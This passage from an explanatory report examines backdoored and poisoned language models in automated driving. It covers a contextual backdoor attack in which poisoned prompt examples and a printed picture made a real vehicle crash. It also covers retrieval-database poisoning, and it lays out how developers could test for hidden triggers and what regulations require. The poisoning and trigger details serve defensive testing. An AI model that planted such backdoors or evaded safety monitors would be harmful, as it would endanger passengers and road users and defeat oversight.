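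Tests on ordinary clips would not have revealed the problem, because the planned paths were slightly closer to the recorded ones with the backdoored world model than with the clean one. The size of the attack test is unclear. Most of the rates correspond to whole numbers of clips out of 80, but 90.3% does not, and the study lists only 28 triggered validation clips for this version.

In a text-based system, a component without a backdoor can still approve a dangerous action after the decision is made. A planner that checks paths against a corrupted forecast would find nothing in the way. Forecasts can also enter the scene description, as they do in Agent-Driver. An emergency brake that measures what is in front of the car now would not be affected by the forecast error. *SanDRA*'s cautious predictions would also be unaffected if the rider was on the obstacle list, because they come from explicit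 limits on movement rather than from training videos.

### A collision with a real vehicle

*Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports an attack that made a real vehicle collide. The vehicle ran a short program that the language model, GPT-3.5, had written from a person's instruction. The model did not choose manoeuvres from a description of the road.

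The researchers poisoned six of the 12 worked examples in the model's prompt and left its weights unchanged. If the instruction contained a word such as "slowly", the model added a call to a function with a harmless name, which the attacker had placed in the vehicle's software. The function searched the camera image for a picture of a dog in a helmet and, if it found one, made the vehicle behave dangerously.

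The trial used a beta version of a commercial automated vehicle on a closed test road. The instruction was to go straight slowly and stop behind a box. With an A4-sized picture in place, the vehicle hit the cardboard boxes in eight of ten runs (95% confidence interval about 49% to 94%). Without the picture, it stopped correctly in all ten. The attack failed in the other two runs because distance and angle kept the camera from recognising the picture.

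Every run of the road trial used the word "slowly", so the trial measures only the effect of the picture. Evidence about the trigger words comes from other tests, such as simulated household tasks. In those tasks, the model wrote the malicious program in 7.5% of cases when the trigger word was absent, and the full attack succeeded in 82.5% of cases when both triggers were present.

It is unclear whether any independent safeguard was active on the road. In three of the eight collisions, the vehicle started to warn and brake in the last half second, but Liu and colleagues do not explain what on board reacted to the danger or whether it had its own sensor. The only sensor they name is a camera. A radar-based emergency brake might have missed the boxes anyway, because cardboard reflects radar poorly. The trial is therefore weak evidence about how a car with a working, separate emergency brake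 would respond to a solid obstacle.

A human driver would have had little chance to react in that half second. Liu and colleagues cite an average reaction time of 2.5 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 35 metres. Braking hard, at 8 m/s², takes another 12 metres. The driver would therefore have to recognise the danger at least 47 metres before the obstacle, where a car that has not yet slowed down may still seem to be driving normally.

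The researchers tested one safeguard on a small robot car, a program that scored how risky the car's driving looked and stopped the car if the score exceeded 50. Over 20 test cases, the attack success rate fell from 95% to 25%, but ordinary performance also dropped by ten points. The program monitored behaviour, so it could work without information about the trigger. The researchers warn that an attacker might tamper with the program too.

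The attack is poor evidence for the gray-bin backdoor because the two differ in several ways. GPT-3.5 wrote the program before the vehicle reached the picture, and ordinary code then looked for the trigger, so no descriptor had to mention the picture and no language model had to respond to it. Replacing GPT-3.5 with a clean copy would not stop the attack, because the poisoned examples would still be in the prompt. The attacker also needed a malicious function in the vehicle's software, and someone who can install that may not need the language model. The attack is still evidence that a printed picture on a real road can be recognised reliably enough to cause collisions.

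### No test of the whole chain

No published study appears to have tested a text-based scene trigger in closed-loop driving with safeguards on. In their driving experiments, Jiao and colleagues tested only the model's written decision. Chen and colleagues ran a closed-loop test in which other cars' movements triggered the backdoor, but their driving agents did not read text. Chen's team left attacks on systems with separate planning modules for future work.

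Repeated decisions do not reliably correct a bad one, even without an attacker. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) tested an untampered driving model in 24 reconstructed street scenes, letting it replan as it approached a stopped vehicle added to the scene. The car had a frontal collision in about one in four scenes without the added vehicle and about four in five with it. With the vehicle added, the car crashed in 13 of the 18 scenes it had previously driven safely. A crash in a test of a backdoored model could therefore have nothing to do with the backdoor, unless an untampered model avoids the same obstacle.

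## What testing would have to cover

A developer who receives a decision model doesn't know whether it has a backdoor or what would trigger it. Testing therefore has to search for unknown triggers and measure what the vehicle would do if one appeared. It also has to cover the parts of the system together. Jiao and colleagues point out that the retrieval database, the prompts and the street can each look harmless alone but make the car do something dangerous when combined.

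The table sets out a possible programme.

| Stage | What to test | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of models and data | Who made the model, who supplied each batch of training data, and whether anyone has altered the files | Share of models and training examples with a known source |
| Scenario descriptor | Real objects at different distances, in different light and from different viewpoints | How often the text mentions the object, and with what name, colour and position |
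| Decision model | Descriptions that differ in one detail | How often the decision changes, compared with a model from another source |
| Retrieval database | The same scene with and without each stored entry | How often an entry makes the decision dangerous |
| Whole vehicle | Simulated and real approaches, with safeguards on and off | Speed, closest distance, hardest braking, collisions |
| Every later update | Each stage that the update could affect | Decisions that differ from the previous version's |

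### Why more driving does not find a backdoor

A long record without accidents is good evidence about ordinary driving. Suppose each trial has a probability *p* of a dangerous decision. The chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and a clean record rules out, with 95% confidence, any *p* that would make this chance smaller than 5%. The limit is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

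because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After a million kilometres without a dangerous acceleration, a developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below three per million kilometres on roads like the ones the cars used.

That limit is far too loose to exclude a backdoor with a rare trigger. Suppose a gray bin stands in a car's lane by chance once every ten million kilometres, though an attacker could put one there on any day. A backdoor that fired every time would cause only 0.1 dangerous accelerations per million kilometres. The test cars would also have about a 90% chance of never meeting such a bin, and they would have to drive 30 million kilometres for a 95% chance of meeting one.

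The trials also have to be independent. Consecutive decisions concern almost the same scene, so counting each encounter with an object as one trial is safer than counting each decision.

Testers can place a rare object on the route themselves instead of waiting for the car to encounter one. If a car approaches a gray bin 300 times without a dangerous decision, the failure rate for gray bins in similar conditions is probably below 1%. But those approaches provide almost no information about mailboxes, so testers have to decide which objects to try.

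### Where the model and its data came from

Before running the model, the developer can record who made it and compare the file's checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, with the one the supplier published. A match shows that the file is the supplier's version, but it doesn't rule out tampering before the supplier released the model.

A developer who has the fine-tuning data can use a program to search it for examples that describe an obstacle in the lane and then recommend accelerating. This search would probably have found most of the 42 trigger scenes in the bin study. Someone who downloads a finished model usually doesn't have that data.

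NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy of attacks and defences, covers statistical methods for cleaning training data. These methods work best when the attacker has poisoned a fairly large share of the data. That is a serious limit if, as Souly and colleagues found, a small and roughly constant number of poisoned examples can be enough to plant a backdoor.

NIST also cites research showing that a backdoor is indistinguishable from a natural feature of the data unless the defender makes some assumption about the attack. Driving has many legitimate rules that tie a particular object to a particular action, such as stopping for a school bus, so a purely statistical search could flag the school bus as readily as the gray bin. The developer knows that accelerating towards a bin is wrong, but that knowledge isn't in the statistics. A test team should write such assumptions down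 because its results will depend on them.

The developer should keep the training data after the model is finished. If someone later finds a backdoor, a technique called poison forensics can trace it to the training examples that caused it, which could identify the contractor or employee responsible.

The developer also needs a comparison model for the later stages. The best choice is a different company's public model, fine-tuned on the developer's own data, because it is unlikely to share a backdoor with the model being tested.

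### Real objects in front of the descriptor

The descriptor tests should use real objects, because nobody seems to have measured how often the text description mentions a bin in the road. A car could approach a gray bin and a blue one in four kinds of light (noon, dusk, low sun and headlights at night) and from three viewpoints (straight ahead, around a bend and partly hidden by a parked van). Ten approaches for each combination would make 240 in total, or 20 hours on a closed track at five minutes each.

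The car passes through every distance on each approach to the bin, so the testers can record how far away the bin was when it first appeared in the text. They should also record the exact words. If the descriptor calls the gray bin "a dark container" at dusk, the testers have to use those words when they test the decision model separately.

Ten approaches are enough to find large problems but not to rule out small ones. If the descriptor never mentions the bin in ten approaches at night, the true rate could still be as high as about 26%. The 3/*n* rule gives 30%, which is slightly too high for so few trials. Lowering this limit to 5% takes about 60 approaches with no mentions.

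None of this requires the decision model to control the car. A human can drive while the sensors record, and the developer can later run any version of the descriptor on the recordings. The recordings cannot show what the sensors would have captured if the car had sped up, which is one reason for the closed-loop tests later.

### The number of possible triggers

Text tests are much cheaper than track tests, but the number of possible triggers is large. Suppose a descriptor can mention 500 kinds of object in 12 colours and 6 positions. That makes

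500 × 12 × 6 = 36,000

single triggers. If the trigger is a combination of two such objects, the number of pairs is

36,000 × 35,999 / 2 ≈ 648 million.

Each candidate trigger has to be tested more than once, because a backdoor may fail to fire even when its trigger is present. The backdoor in PaLM2 fired in 36% of the street scenes. At that rate, and assuming that the streets are independent, a candidate has to be tested in seven different streets for a 95% chance of at least one dangerous decision if it is the real trigger. Testing all 36,000 single triggers this way takes 252,000 answers. If an answer takes five seconds, one copy of the model would finish in about 15 days, and 100 copies in parallel would finish in under four hours.

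Testing each pair of triggers once would take one copy of the model about 103 years, or 100 copies about a year. Testing even the single triggers on a track would take 250 days of round-the-clock driving, at ten minutes per trigger.

Testers can reduce the work by putting several objects in one description. A description with ten objects covers 45 pairs, so covering all the pairs would take at least 14.4 million descriptions instead of 648 million. But even a model without a backdoor would slow down for a road full of objects, and the extra objects might keep a backdoor from being triggered.

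A simpler descriptor shrinks the problem more reliably. If its template has no slot for colour, only 3,000 single triggers and about 4.5 million pairs remain, and a hundred copies of the model could test every pair once in under three days. Developers choosing between a template and free text usually think about what the decision model needs to know, but they could also consider that they can test a small, fixed vocabulary almost completely. With a free-text descriptor, the 36,000 is an underestimate, because the descriptor may use several names for the same object.

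A backdoor is easier to find if it also fires in near-miss scenes. Suppose the trigger is a gray bin, and the backdoor also fires for 12% of bins in other colours, the rate GPT-3.5 showed for near-miss scenes. A tester who tries each of the other 11 colours once would have about a 75% chance of seeing at least one wrong decision without trying gray. A more selective backdoor would be harder to detect this way.

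### Changing one irrelevant detail

A paired test gives the model two descriptions that differ in one detail that should not affect its decision. For example, a driver should slow down for a bin in the lane whether it is gray or blue. If the model's decision changes with the colour, the tester needs to find out why.

For example, a test could run 50 street descriptions with a bin in the lane, each once with "gray" and once with "blue". The totals below match the rates for GPT-3.5 in the bin study, 39 and 6 accelerations out of 50, but the way they divide into pairs is invented.

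| | Accelerates for the blue bin | Does not accelerate for the blue bin |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerates for the gray bin | 5 | 34 |
| Does not accelerate for the gray bin | 1 | 10 |

Only the 35 pairs with different decisions count as evidence about colour. If colour made no difference, each of these pairs would be equally likely to differ in either direction, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 34 to 1 would be about two in a billion.

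Testers need a strict threshold because they should expect about 1,800 false alarms if they make 36,000 such comparisons at the usual 5% level. Dividing 5% by 36,000 gives a threshold of about 1.4 in a million, which the result for the gray bin still meets easily.

Untampered models also react to irrelevant text. When Jiao and colleagues added a trigger phrase to the street scenes, the accuracy of models fine-tuned without a backdoor changed by two to eight percentage points. For GPT-3.5 without fine-tuning, it changed by ten points, or five scenes out of 50. More decisions than that may have changed, because newly correct and newly wrong decisions offset each other in the accuracy figure. A tester should therefore run the same pairs on the comparison model, and should also repeat identical descriptions to measure how often each model's decision changes anyway.

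A decision may change for legitimate reasons rather than because of a backdoor. Replacing a bin with a football in the description can change the decision because a child may follow the football, and a traffic light's colour should affect the decision too. For details like these, comparing the model's decisions with the other model's is more useful than comparing its own decisions on the two descriptions.

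Paired tests would miss several kinds of backdoor:

- A crude backdoor may fire for almost any obstacle, as GPT-3.5's first version did, so changing the bin's colour would reveal almost nothing. A plain check for acceleration towards obstacles would catch it.
- If the trigger is a gray bin on a wet road, changing the bin's colour on dry roads has no effect.
- If the trigger is a movement by other cars, it is hard to alter the movement without also altering the correct decision.
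- If the backdoor is in the descriptor, the testers never activate it, because they write the descriptions themselves.

### Testing the stored advice

Since a poisoned database entry can contain sensible advice, testers have to check how each entry affects the decision. Trying a few scenes with a bin could easily miss the backdoor, because the retriever often picks other entries.

Testers can avoid this by bypassing the retriever and putting each entry into the prompt in turn. In the bin study, the backdoor fired whenever the prompt contained a poisoned entry, so one trial per entry might be enough. At five seconds per trial, testing a database of 10,000 entries would take about 14 hours. If an entry gives good advice but turns a safe decision into a dangerous one, something else in the entry is influencing the model.

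The retriever still needs a separate test to measure how often real scenes would make it return a suspicious entry. A higher rate makes the problem more urgent, but a developer should remove the entry even if the rate is low.

### From a wrong decision to a moving car

A closed-loop simulation can show whether a dangerous decision leads to a dangerous movement. A useful design varies the color of the bin (gray or blue), the decision model (suspect or comparison), and the safeguards (on or off). Testing all eight combinations on 50 simulated streets takes 400 runs.

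Runs with safeguards off are most likely to reveal a backdoor. If testers always leave the emergency brake on, a car that keeps accelerating towards gray bins may never hit one, and reporting "no collisions" would be misleading. Runs with safeguards on measure the danger to people. Both kinds of run need a car following behind, since a backdoor might also cause needless braking.

Software can already produce many of the scenes. *PlannerForge* (Gao, Müller and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to automate tests of motion planners. A tester can type a request, such as a junction in Munich with light traffic. The language model converts the request into settings, and other programs fetch the real street map and simulate the traffic. Further modules search a library of scenes, edit them, run the planner and explain the results.

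PlannerForge turned 193 of 200 requests into scenes that would run, compared with 144 for an earlier tool. At least 94% of its edits to existing scenes were physically valid, compared with 31% for an older method. But errors accumulate when the modules run one after another, and even with commercial models only 83% of requests got through the whole chain. If a tester sent all 36,000 single triggers through a chain with that success rate, about 6,100 would never reach the car, and the developer would have to count them as untested.

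PlannerForge changes the routes, driving styles and number of other vehicles, and the destination of the car under test. It doesn't change the colour of roadside objects, so a search for object triggers needs an extra module. It also tests only planners, so the tester has to connect the descriptor and the decision model.

*AnchorDrive* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) generates dangerous traffic from a written request, such as a request for another car to cut in and cause a rear-end collision. A language model first steers both cars in a simulator. A second model then redraws their paths to look more like recorded driving. A tool like this could help test for triggers that consist of other cars' movements, as in the study by Chen and colleagues.

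AnchorDrive searches for situations that end in a collision. A backdoor may activate in an easy scene, where a model without the backdoor would slow down, and a search for difficult traffic could skip thousands of such scenes.

Simulation cannot replace all track tests. After finding a suspicious object in text or simulation tests, the team should put a soft replica of it on a closed track and let the complete system drive, with a safety driver on board. This takes far fewer runs than searching for triggers on the track, because the team already knows which object to test.

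### Planting a harmless backdoor

A test team that finds no backdoor may have tested a clean model, or its methods may be poor. One way to tell the difference is a blind exercise in which a separate team plants backdoors in some copies of a model and the testers try to identify those copies. The planted behaviour should be harmless, such as writing an agreed code word in the log, and the altered copies should never go into a vehicle or leave the organisation.

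Suppose testers receive ten models with a backdoor and ten without. If they identify eight of the ten backdoored models, the 95% confidence interval for their detection rate is about 49% to 94%. If they wrongly flag none of the clean models, their false alarm rate could still be as high as 26%. Developers currently have no estimate of either rate, and a test with twenty models would give them only a rough one.

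Detection and false-alarm rates matter because tampering is presumably rare. If 10 of 1,000 supplied models had a backdoor, and testers found 80% of backdoors but wrongly flagged 10% of clean models, they would flag 8 models correctly and 99 wrongly. A flag would be right about 7% of the time. The testers would clear the other 893 models, including two with a backdoor. With rates like these, a flag should lead to more tests rather than a public accusation against the supplier.

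The result applies only to backdoors like the planted ones. If every exercise uses a coloured object, the testers will get better at finding coloured objects. The planting team should also use traffic situations and database entries, and the testers should not know which kinds to expect. A harmless planted action may be easier or harder to find than a dangerous one. A code word stands out in a log, but a check for acceleration towards obstacles would never catch it.

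### Testing again after every update

An update can introduce a backdoor or make it possible to trigger an existing one. Suppose the decision model has a backdoor for gray bins, but the old descriptor never mentions colour. A new descriptor that includes colours would let gray bins trigger the backdoor, even though the decision model has not changed. A developer who retests only the component that changed would miss this.

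The easiest precaution is to keep every recording and description from earlier tests and run them through the new version of the system. Testers can then examine the decisions that differ and separate the changes the update was meant to make from unintended ones, such as a new tendency to accelerate near one kind of object.

Testing would also need to cover updates. NIST lists three real poisoning incidents: Microsoft's Tay chatbot in 2016, Google's Gmail spam filter and the malware-checking service VirusTotal. In each case, the attackers supplied their material after the system's release, while it was still learning from new data. A manufacturer that retrains its models on recordings from customers' cars also depends on data it does not fully control.

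Experts on vehicle rules disagree about how much checking each retraining needs. A UN document summarised on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, treats a retrained model as a new version that needs fresh validation and a controlled release under the UN's software-update rules. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed an "AI Management System", which would regulate how a manufacturer handles its data, development and changes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, model updates would then not need re-approval. The proposal could improve records of where data came from, but an authority would rely on the manufacturer's own process to notice a poisoned update.

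### What the rules and standards require

*UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), a set of international vehicle cybersecurity rules published by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), comes close to legally requiring manufacturers to guard against a poisoned model. To get a vehicle type approved, a manufacturer must manage risks from its suppliers, assess a long list of threats and any other relevant risks, and carry out "appropriate and sufficient testing" of its security measures. The regulation does not mention machine learning or training data, and it mentions "backdoors" only as an example of how an intruder might get into a server.

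Two of the listed threats still fit a tampered decision model. One is hardware or software "engineered to enable an attack". The required response is to follow cybersecurity best practice, which leaves the manufacturer to choose the tests. The other is software that someone manipulates before an update, while the update process stays intact. This threat requires a secure update procedure, but such a procedure would still deliver a model that had already been poisoned.

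The approval authority checks the manufacturer's documents and tests a sample of the security measures, focusing on the risks that the manufacturer rated as high. If a manufacturer rates backdoors as a low risk, the authority may never test for them. More helpfully, manufacturers must keep data that allows an investigation after an attack, and must notify the authority of changes that affect cybersecurity. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the proposed amendments to the regulation that experts forwarded in June 2026 concern vehicles built in several stages.

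UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN forum approved new rules for automated driving itself in June. The rules are not yet in force as UN Regulation 185. The United Nations (2026) gave the countries involved six months to object in a formal notice of 30 July, and the regulation will fail only if more than a fifth of them do.

The new rules rely mainly on the manufacturer's safety management, its monitoring of cars in use, and a safety case, which is a documented argument that the system is safe. Strict pass-or-fail tests play a smaller part, according to the meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). This lets a manufacturer include paired tests and planted backdoors in its safety case, but the case may leave out poisoned models if the people who write and review it don't think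 of them.

In October 2026 the United Kingdom pointed out that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching provision for assessing them. Japan raised concerns about systems in which one AI model does the entire driving task, because it is hard to reproduce their decisions or find the cause of an accident. A text-based system has an advantage here because investigators can rerun the stored description. A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would have manufacturers report any cybersecurity threat they identify against a safety-relevant control unit, rather than only actual compromises. This would make it harder to argue that manufacturers need not report a dormant backdoor.

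ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is inadequate, for example when a camera cannot recognise an object in fog. A deliberate backdoor fits better under ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles. Both were first published before researchers began using language models to make driving decisions, so a developer has to adapt the standards' general methods to a poisoned model. UNECE Regulation 155 mentions both only as examples of what an authority's staff should know, and does not require manufacturers to follow them.

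A newer specification, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), also known as ISO/PAS 8800, deals directly with AI in cars. It has sections on analysing datasets for safety problems, testing AI components, comparing virtual with physical tests, and re-approving a model after retraining. It covers undesired behaviour caused by inadequate outputs and errors, but neither poisoning nor security appears in the headings of its chapters on data, testing and operation. A developer could treat poisoned examples as another kind of faulty data, but ordinary checks for labelling mistakes may not find examples that someone has written to look plausible. In February 2026 the specification reached ISO's stage 90.92, the code for a document due for revision, so ISO could add poisoning to the revised version.

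NIST's taxonomy covers poisoned models and data in far more detail than Regulation 155, but it is a reference work and imposes no duties. NIST notes that most defences against backdoors were developed for image classifiers and fixed trigger patterns, and that triggers defined by meaning would challenge many of these defences. It calls the design of models that can withstand poisoning in the supply chain "a critical open problem". The taxonomy has no ready-made standard backdoor test that a regulator could require.

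### What a test report should state

A reader should be able to tell from a test report what the developer tested and what remains unknown. At a minimum, the report should state:

- the exact versions of the descriptor, decision model, database and safeguards, where each came from, and which training data the developer could inspect
- what the testers assumed about the attacker and the dangerous action
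- which objects, colours, positions, wordings and combinations they tried, and how many planned tests failed to run
- whether each trigger was a line of text, an edited picture, a simulated object or a real one
- the number of independent scenes behind every rate, with a confidence interval, including for rates of zero
- which scenes count towards the false activation rate, with a separate figure for near-miss scenes
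- the comparison model's results on the same scenes
- what the vehicle did with safeguards on and with them off
- how many planted backdoors the testers found, how many they missed, and how many clean models they wrongly accused
- which later changes to the system would make the results out of date
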